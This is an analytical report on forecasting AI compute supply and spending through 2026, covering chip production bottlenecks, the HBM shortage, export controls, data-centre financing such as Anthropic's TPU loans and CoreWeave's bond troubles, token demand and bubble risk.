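Epoch AI calculates how much of each input a given number of chips has used up. Turned round, its formulas give the number of chips that each input allows:

Chips from logic wafers = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Chips from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Chips from memory = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

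Yield is the share of parts that work. All three calculations include packaging yield because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it. Compute is the lowest of the three results multiplied by the H100-equivalents per chip.

Nvidia's 2026 production is a good test. TSMC made about 133,000 3 nm wafers a month in late 2025, and IFP reports that it is expected to make 140,000 to 200,000 a month by the end of 2026. If output rises steadily to the middle of that range, TSMC will make about 1.8 million wafers over the year. If 60% of them go to AI and Nvidia gets three-quarters of those, as it did in 2025, Nvidia will have about 800,000. Each wafer fits about 60 dies of the largest printable size. Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of dies work, and at 65%, about 39 of the 60 do. Each chip in Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, uses two of these dies. If 93% of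 chips survive packaging, each wafer yields about 18 chips.

Epoch AI's figures imply packaging capacity of about 1.02 million wafers in 2026. If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of 59%, it would get about 600,000 of them. A package with two large dies and eight memory stacks covers about 2,700 square millimetres, so roughly 15 packages fit on a wafer, and 14 of them work.

The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was running at $45 billion a year in late 2025. SK Hynix and Micron weren't due to start mass production at their new factories before 2027, and IFP estimates that Samsung's expansion would add 10% to world supply by the end of 2026. Average supply over 2026 would then be about 5% higher, worth $47 billion at 2025 prices. HBM costs $10 to $20 a gigabyte. At $15, Nvidia's 69% share would be 2.16 billion gigabytes, enough for 7.5 million B300 or Rubin chips at 288 gigabytes each.

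The last column uses 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, the average in Epoch AI's forecast of Nvidia's 2026 output.

| Input | Nvidia's supply in 2026 | Supply needed per chip | Chips allowed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic wafers | 800,000 wafers | 1/18 of a wafer | 14.4 million | 56 million |
| Packaging | 600,000 wafers | 1/14 of a wafer | 8.4 million | 33 million |
| HBM | 2.16 billion GB | 310 GB | 7.0 million | 27 million |

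Memory limits production to 7 million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the first depends on the assumed price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At $10 a gigabyte, the limit would be 10.5 million chips, and at $20 it would be only 5.2 million. Measuring memory supply in dollars is also risky during a shortage, when the market can double in value without anyone making more memory.

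The wafer figure is the least reliable of the three. AI servers also need networking chips and ordinary processors from the same factories, and Nvidia still makes the B300 on a 4 nm process, so the estimate of 14.4 million chips doesn't disprove reports that 3 nm wafers are scarce. The packaging data also conflict. IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, which it describes as more than half of TSMC's output. That would be about 80% of output on Epoch AI's capacity figures, and enough for more than 11 million chips.

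Even a correct chip count could lead to a wrong estimate of compute. If all 5.9 million chips were B300s, they would amount to 15 million H100-equivalents, a third less than Epoch AI's estimate. Making up the difference depends on how many of the much faster Rubin chips Nvidia ships before the end of the year.

### Estimating sales from company accounts

Company accounts provide a separate check on how many chips factories produced. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks, and divides each model's revenue by an average price. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia disclosed $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, which is roughly 300,000 chips at about $37,000 each.

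Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (mainly H100s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total number of chips was close to Huang's, but a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so its estimate of total compute was about 7% too low.

Google doesn't disclose how many of its TPU chips it buys, but Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its AI revenue. That revenue was $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of it came from custom AI chips, and Google accounted for around 90% of that portion, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a chip by adding up the cost of its parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. With a gross margin of 60%, that cost is 40% of the price, so the price is around $12,000.

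Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are also faster, the compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about a third of what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia ships in an average quarter of 2026. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. It earned less than that from AI in all of 2025.

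Such estimates can be far off when a company discloses little. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from the size of data centres that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8, whereas Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most chips extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

### The 2026 memory shortage

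HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so a memory maker that switches a production line to HBM gives up three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. AI chips also need more HBM with each generation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288. Memory makers entered this boom with too few factories because they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. They used to be able to raise output by packing more data onto each wafer as well, but CNAS reports that those gains have stalled over the past decade.

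Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and prices of flash memory, used for storage, by more than 300%. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, an 80% margin, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

AI companies can afford these prices more easily than other buyers. Doubling the price of HBM would add about $4,300 to the cost of a B300, which sells for around $40,000. Makers of phones and computers have much thinner margins, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that they are already passing the cost on to consumers. Industry analysts expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming chips for the year, the first such gap in nearly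 three decades.

The quantity of memory available matters more for AI output than its price. Once AI designers buy almost all the HBM in the world, they can't get more by outbidding other buyers and have to wait for memory makers to convert production lines or build new ones. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand. Meta is keeping some old servers running longer because the shortage prevents it from buying enough replacements.

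Memory suppliers expect the shortage to last for years. SK Hynix's chief executive said 2027 would probably be the worst year (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026), and in October the company still thought the shortage could last through 2030. Samsung also expects 2027 to be worse than 2026, but its forecast extends only to 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). By late October both companies were raising investment, but Wang reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026) that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can start up.

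Others expect the shortage to ease much sooner. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell forecasts that the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027 and that the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, *Sigmaintell*, 2026). Some investors worry about a surplus even before 2029 (Wang, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, 2026).

Memory makers have a reason to predict a long shortage, since worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. Their forecast for 2027 is still the more convincing one, because any factory that could relieve the shortage that year would have to be nearly finished already. By 2029, the factories that companies are starting now will be open, and whether the shortage continues will depend mostly on AI demand, which memory makers can't predict any better than other forecasters.

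### Why chip makers hold back

SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that money comes from one-off gains on an investment.

Memory manufacturers are cautious about expanding because they have overbuilt before. A memory factory costs billions of dollars and opens years after the decision to build it, often when demand has already fallen. CNAS recounts how repeated gluts reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones today. Building too much can bankrupt a company, while building too little loses it some sales. During the shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to secure enough supply. Manufacturers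 expanded to meet those orders and were left with idle factories. Utilities also receive inflated estimates of demand when one developer applies for power in four places.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Wei also said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC could supply. That figure may overstate real need, because customers who expect to receive a third of what they ask for have a good reason to ask for more.

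TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. The 2026 shortage is a result of those budgets. For the same reason, chip makers' current spending is a better guide to supply in 2028 than their customers' stated demand.

Binding contracts can make expansion less risky. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into multi-year agreements, and SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. These contracts protect the suppliers only if the buyers can still pay in a downturn. Investors doubt this so much that SK Hynix's shares traded at about half their mid-year peak even after a record quarter.

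### Export controls and Taiwan

Government decisions can change chip supply faster than factories can. In April 2025 the US stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a slower chip designed for China, which left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 chips it couldn't deliver. Export controls also distort the data forecasters use. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. The share of world HBM supply that Epoch AI couldn't trace to the four US designers rose to 36% in the fourth quarter of 2024, then fell to 15% in the next quarter.

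Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depends heavily on stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. About 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and another 750,000 use slower memory because HBM is scarce. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's chip factories also can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements before 2030. Extrapolating from Huawei's recent growth would leave out these limits, since the stockpile can be used only once.

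Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026, from satellite images and company disclosures, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put that at 7% of Colossus 2, but it is nearer 5% using the later estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, so each H100-equivalent takes 2.1 kilowatts, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. One site can't show how much compute China has in total, because its companies may spread their chips over many smaller sites. Using customs import records, Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including chips made there, and the US has 72%.

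US policy could raise China's share quickly. In January 2026 the US government began to allow sales of the H200, an upgraded H100, to China under licence. IFP estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s, which would provide about four times the compute China could make for itself that year. But a million H200s would only slightly exceed Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, probably because that figure includes chips made with foreign parts. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers sales of three million, which would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

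These exports would also reduce the world's total computing power. If the supply of HBM is fixed, the memory in 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that the US would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Nvidia's production already reflects this trade-off. In March 2026, while sales to China were stalled, it moved capacity from the H200 to Rubin.

A disruption in Taiwan would be far worse, because most of TSMC's advanced factories are there. Past sales can't be used to estimate the effect of a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave the world with 38% of the compute projected from the trend, even if every existing chip kept working. TSMC's first factory in Arizona already makes 4 nm chips and the company plans five more factories, but these can't replace lost output until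 they are finished.

Forecasters can treat a halt in chip production as a separate scenario instead of slightly lowering the growth rate. If the chance of a halt is 2% a year, the central forecast hardly changes, but the chance of a halt within four years is almost 8%. At the low end, a 90% range leaves out only 5% of outcomes, so its lower bound would fall within the halt scenario.

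## Estimating how much money will be spent and whether demand will repay it

Chip makers and utilities add capacity when someone commits to pay for it. A forecast of compute therefore needs an estimate of how much AI companies and their lenders will spend. Their spending depends on what a gigawatt of data center capacity costs and how much revenue it can earn.

### What a gigawatt costs

The loans for Anthropic's new data centres give a recent price for both the equipment and the buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. Others lent $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Equipment and buildings together come to about $45 billion per gigawatt.

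Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the cost per gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to a sponsored article in The Information. The same article cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030 and nearly $7 trillion of total investment, which also works out to $45 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's general cost model, used earlier for a site full of B200s, gives $38 billion. Its figure for land and buildings is close to Anthropic's, so the gap comes from the computing equipment, which is $26 billion in Epoch AI's model and $34.5 billion in Anthropic's figures.

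The Anthropic figures contain two errors that partly cancel. The TPU order is for more than 1 GW, so $34.5 billion overstates the cost of 1 GW. The building figure counts only debt, so it understates the cost where developers also put in their own money, as they usually do. Debt per gigawatt ranges from $7.7 billion at one of the five sites to $13.3 billion at two others, probably as much because developers contributed different amounts as because construction costs differed. An estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt seems reasonable. At that price, $1 trillion buys 20 to 25 GW.

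### How long the chips last

To convert the purchase price into a yearly cost, the forecaster must assume how long the chips will last. Suppose an owner borrows $34.5 billion for chips at 6%, about the average rate on Anthropic's TPU debt, and repays it in equal yearly amounts over the chips' life. Repaying $10.6 billion for buildings over 20 years at 7.75%, the rate at one of the five sites, adds $1.1 billion a year, and electricity adds about $0.7 billion.

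| Assumed chip life | Chips, per year | Total per GW, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.9 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 4 years | $10.0 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 5 years | $8.2 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 6 years | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 8 years | $5.6 billion | $7.4 billion |

Assuming the hardware lasts three years instead of six raises the yearly cost by two-thirds, which is a bigger effect than the whole disagreement over the purchase price. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes that servers and network equipment last six years and that data centres last 7 to 40. Anthropic's lease on the TPUs runs for five years.

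An executive at CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, told The Information's panel that much older models, the V100 and A100, still earn strong returns. CoreWeave has an interest in lenders believing this, but the rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 supports the claim. But efficiency gains of 40% a year mean that a new chip does over five times as much work per watt as one bought five years earlier, so an owner who can't get more power may do better by replacing chips that still work. Chips stay in use longest when new ones are scarce, so a forecaster who expects chip supply to catch up with demand should also assume that chips will be retired sooner.

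### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Until 2026 the largest cloud companies could pay for nearly all their capital expenditure from operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. It fitted exponential trends to three years of quarterly figures, up to March 2026, from the regulatory filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%.

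Spending overtook operating cash flow when it was forecast to. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Spending had not exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

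This success is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it looks, because spending on Epoch AI's trend lines was already about 85% of cash flow in early 2026, and any fast growth would have closed the gap within a few quarters. The projected growth rates were far from accurate. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) gives figures for four of the companies, excluding Oracle. In the third quarter, their capital expenditure was 108% higher than a year before, while their operating cash flow was only 10.4% higher.

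The projected dates for single companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends had Alphabet's spending exceeding its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's doing so in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet reached that point by the second quarter of 2026, and Meta in the third. 王 (2026) points out in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that a fine and a build-up of TPU stock made Alphabet's third quarter look worse than its underlying business. However, the $5.2 billion fine explains only part of the $9.1 billion deficit. Microsoft's cash flow still exceeded its spending by $18.6 billion. Epoch AI had warned that these were simple extrapolations, and a forecaster should trust the projection for the total more than those for single companies.

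Professional analysts did no better on spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion by late October. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because other firms were late delivering data centres.

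Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Companies' existing commitments support a large increase. At the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times what it expects to spend in 2026. However, these purchases run over several years and include energy and stock for resale.

The companies have so far covered the shortfall by paying their shareholders less and raising money from investors. The five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. They issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and almost $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and in October Microsoft sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017. None of the four is about to run out of money. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities when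 it reported its first deficit, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

If current trends continue, financing for the five companies looks adequate for 2027 and doubtful for 2028. If their spending and cash flow are both $750 billion in 2026 and then follow Epoch AI's trends, spending reaches $1,275 billion in 2027 and cash flow $923 billion. The companies would have to raise the remaining amount, about $350 billion, which is less than they were already borrowing per year in early 2026. In 2028 the gap is over $1 trillion. Investors might supply that too, but they have not yet done so. S&P expects the large companies' deficits to last through 2027 and end only by 2029.

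The total compute of new chips sold has been growing 2.5 times a year while spending grew 1.7 times, so a dollar has bought roughly 1.5 times as much compute each year. If that trend continued but spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year, new compute would still grow about 1.8 times a year. This estimate is rough because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and warehouses, and the memory shortage may slow the fall in the price of compute.

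### Who lent to Anthropic, and on what terms

AI developers have much less cash than the cloud companies, so their borrowing is a better test of whether finance limits compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Repaying a $34.5 billion loan for the chips alone over five years would have taken about $8.2 billion a year, nearly all of that revenue.

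A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors instead of Anthropic borrowing it directly. It buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed.

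The lenders are in three groups:

| Amount lent | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | before the $4.5 billion | yes |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | before the $4.5 billion | yes |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

Lenders who relied only on Anthropic and the racks for repayment wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than lenders with a guarantee from Broadcom. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI notes that this is an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

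The 8.5% is slightly above the mid-October average yield of 8.41% on speculative-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider to carry a substantial risk of default, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That average was an 18-month high, so it was lower when Anthropic's lenders agreed their terms. They were willing to lend to a very young company, and treated its last-in-line debt as somewhat riskier than an ordinary speculative bond.

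The buildings follow the same pattern with different companies. At each of the five sites, a project company borrows to build, then rents the finished space to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, the site run by the developer TeraWulf, lenders still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that they are allowing for construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

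Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. Revenue growth since the deals took shape has strengthened that conclusion. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion, so the payments on the chips would take about a sixth of it.

Broadcom guaranteed all but 13% of the TPU loan, so the loan is weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in Anthropic than its full amount suggests. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips would cost $690 billion. Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of that if it covered the same proportion, compared with its 2025 AI revenue of $20 billion. A fall in AI demand that stopped Anthropic from paying would also shrink Broadcom's sales, weakening the guarantees when lenders need them most.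 A larger programme probably depends on lenders accepting the developers' own credit.

### The October 2026 sell-off

Two months after Epoch AI published its analysis, lenders became less willing to lend to weaker borrowers. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. It issued bonds in June with a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they were trading at a yield of about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield on another CoreWeave bond passed 16%, and the company's shares fell more than 15% in a day.

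Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost around 10% of the insured amount per year. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) converts this to a 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The chance is 63% if lenders would recover half their money, but 49% if they would recover only a quarter, because the same premium would then cover a larger loss. Both figures probably overstate the chance of default, because sellers of the insurance charge for bearing the risk as well as for the expected loss.

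CoreWeave's problem is the cost of its debt, since it has no shortage of customers. In the third quarter its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, but it paid $846 million in net interest and lost $709 million (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). It planned $37–39 billion of capital expenditure for the year, about three times its annual revenue. Refinancing $10 billion at 15% instead of 9.675% would add about $530 million a year in interest. In November it raised its revenue forecast and ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

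Other data-centre companies had trouble. 张, in *AI数据中心泡沫将近？*, counts five stock-market listings that ran into difficulty within a month. One was Nscale's. The British neocloud hoped for a valuation of about $30 billion, but investors told it that $16–19 billion was more likely. The average price of bonds that finance risky data-centre projects fell from 101.5 in June to 94.7 in October.

Nscale also shows that signed contracts don't guarantee spending. It had signed contracts worth $103.4 billion, but those already in operation were worth $2.6 billion. Anthropic accounts for up to $44.6 billion of the total and can withdraw without further obligation, so a forecaster who estimated demand by adding up such contracts would include money that Anthropic may never spend.

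Part of the sell-off had nothing to do with AI. On the day CoreWeave's shares fell, an unexpectedly high inflation figure briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found it hard to name a single cause. Analysts at Goldman Sachs interpreted the episode as lenders becoming more selective, distinguishing companies that can fund their own growth from those that depend on continued borrowing.

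That reading fits both Anthropic's loans and CoreWeave's troubles, and it limits what we can conclude about total compute from what happened in October. CoreWeave's capital expenditure is about 5% of what the four largest companies plan to spend. While chips are scarce, if a neocloud cancels an order, the chips mostly go to other buyers. World compute would fall short only if the remaining buyers couldn't afford the chips that factories make.

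### Is there enough demand for the output?

Lenders ultimately get their money back from people who pay to use AI. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average somewhat less than a word, and developers usually charge by the token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compares that number with demand.

The supply estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of world compute at the end of 2025, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. A chip first processes the whole input, at a speed limited mostly by how fast it can calculate. It then produces the answer one token at a time, at a speed limited mostly by how fast it can read the model from memory. Good software runs these two steps at the same time for different users, so the slower step limits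 the chip's overall speed.

Epoch AI adjusted this theoretical model to match 111 real test runs. In the adjusted model, a rack of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The 27,000 GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and adding the faster GB300s brings the total to 20 billion. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in long programming sessions, the total is only 500 million a second. Epoch AI expects both totals to grow 3.4 times a year.

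The demand estimate is cruder. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch AI estimates that if the roughly 14 million software engineers worldwide who use AI daily used as much as these employees do, they would use 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second. It bases the growth rate on the number of tokens that Google and the whole industry process, which has been rising about tenfold a year.

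With constant growth rates, the date when demand catches up with supply follows from a short formula:

Years until crossing = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

This calculation assumes both estimates apply to the end of 2025. If supply was 20 billion tokens a second and demand was 4 billion, supply started five times larger and demand catches up after 1.5 years, in mid-2027. If demand was 0.2 billion, supply started a hundred times larger and demand catches up after 4.3 years, in spring 2030. For the longest requests, supply of 0.5 billion was already far below the high demand estimate but 2.5 times the low one, in which case demand catches up in late 2026.

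The growth rate of demand matters more than the starting ratio. If demand grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would overtake supply in early 2030 instead of mid-2027. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed in May, since its later estimate for agents was 4.6 times a year. That change alone would delay the mid-2027 date to about January 2028.

The tenfold figure is the weakest number in the calculation. It counts tokens that companies actually served, and they can't serve more than their chips produce. Served tokens have grown faster than hardware because newer, smaller models need less compute per token. The supply line assumes the model stays the same, so part of the apparent difference between demand growth and supply growth comes from comparing different kinds of token. Epoch AI also notes that nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens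 or how long the requests were, and that prices changed over the period. The engineers' figure leaves out everyone who isn't an engineer, and it assumes that millions of employers would pay what Apple and Meta do.

For investors, it is more useful to compare demand with cost. The GB200s and GB300s in the estimate need 7 to 8 GW of IT power, which costs about $75 billion a year at $10 billion per gigawatt. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, owners would have to sell about 600 million output tokens a second to cover that cost, before counting revenue from input tokens or spending on staff. Epoch AI's demand range runs from a third of this amount to almost seven times as much, so token counts alone can't show whether the chips will pay for themselves.

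Demand for computing power may never visibly exceed supply, because prices would rise first. Epoch AI expects that developers would then reserve the largest models for work that justifies the cost, such as programming, while other users moved to smaller ones. Chip owners would benefit. Forecasters can look for signs of such a shortage in chip rental prices and usage limits, which are easier to observe than world demand.

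### Ordering before the revenue arrives

A developer has to order compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that doing so would bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes the opposite problem, in which Anthropic ran short of servers and capped usage at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits.

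In this example, a developer chooses how much compute to lease two years ahead. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion a year and can support $20 billion of revenue. Other costs are $5 billion a year. Demand could be $20 billion, $40 billion or $80 billion. The table shows the yearly profit in each case.

| Order | Demand $20 billion | Demand $40 billion | Demand $80 billion | Average if equally likely |
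|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | +$5 billion | +$5 billion | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| 2 GW | −$5 billion | +$15 billion | +$15 billion | +$8.3 billion |
| 4 GW | −$25 billion | −$5 billion | +$35 billion | +$1.7 billion |

Ordering 2 GW gives the best average result, even though the developer has to turn away half its customers when demand is high. Ordering 4 GW does as well only if the chance of high demand reaches one half. Even then, many developers would refuse, because losing $25 billion a year on a five-year lease could put them out of business. The example doesn't account for the chance that customers who are turned away won't come back. Amodei has indicated that he would still rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much capacity.

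A careful developer will thus run short of computing capacity whenever demand is higher than expected. Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, and no sensible order placed in 2025 would have covered that growth. Shortages in 2026 don't prove that developers will need everything they have since ordered for 2028, but they do suggest that developers' orders are cautious estimates of their own demand, provided the contracts are binding. If a contract has an exit clause like the one in Nscale's, a developer can order enough for the best case and leave its supplier with the loss if demand is lower.

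### The case for and against a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for assets than the assets will earn. Loose lending is one warning sign. Fortune (2025) reported in December that a borrower had sought a loan for 150% of a data centre's construction cost and that companies were using financial engineering to keep debts off their balance sheets. Another warning sign is that Google and Broadcom are providing guarantees for customers who buy Google's and Broadcom's chips.

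Some critics also doubt the technology. An essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking three years after ChatGPT's release reported growing fears that larger models would not lead to human-level AI. That argument looks much weaker now, because models have improved a great deal and customers' spending has risen with them. The financial worry doesn't depend on that argument, because AI can be very useful and still earn less than its owners paid. Peter Hanbury, a partner at the consulting firm Bain, says four separate things have to go right to justify the investment (Obando, 2026, *A $6 trillion question hangs over the AI construction boom*).

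Most of the evidence against a bubble is about customer demand. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come. All five of the largest spenders are profitable, unlike many companies in the internet boom of the 1990s.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft expect to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If 65% goes on servers that last six years, as in Alphabet's latest quarter, and the rest on buildings that last 20, this spending adds about $74 billion a year to their costs. If the servers last three years, it adds $138 billion. By comparison, the companies' combined cloud revenue was about $39 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

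If the new equipment lasts six years, the growth in revenue covers its cost twice over, leaving money for power, staff and interest, but if it lasts three years, almost nothing is left for them. The comparison is rough. It may understate the return because much of the equipment bought in 2026 has yet to earn anything and some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses. It may also overstate the return because part of Google's growth came from selling TPU systems outright, which brings in money once, rather than every year as renting would. It is therefore more useful to argue about how long chips last than about whether AI in general is a bubble.

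*How Big Tech’s $630b AI splurge will fall short*, a Reuters column, argues that companies will struggle to turn their 2026 budgets into working data centres, a risk that comes before weak demand. Microsoft's underspending supports this. Chips also lose value while they sit idle.

A fall in share and bond prices would reduce future compute by much less than it reduced investors' wealth. Chips already installed would keep running, if necessary under new owners who had bought them cheaply. If outside investors stopped funding the five largest companies in 2027 and the companies' cash flow still grew on trend, the companies could spend $923 billion. That is 28% less than the trend of $1,275 billion, but more than in 2026. Neoclouds and AI developers don't have such cash flow, so they would have to cut spending much more. If share and bond prices fell because customers left, the large companies'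 cash flow would also grow more slowly.

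## Estimating how long the building will take

A company can have the money and the chips for a data centre and still wait years for the site. A forecast of compute therefore needs a realistic opening date for each site, and the date in the developer's press release is often too early.

### From land to running chips

A developer first looks for land, mainly in places where power is easy to get. Distance from users matters little because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to travel, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. The developer then applies for permits, arranges a grid connection or its own generators, orders transformers to change the voltage of the incoming power, puts up the buildings and installs the chips. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter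 Capacity Is Canceled* that all this can take more than four years from the purchase of the land.

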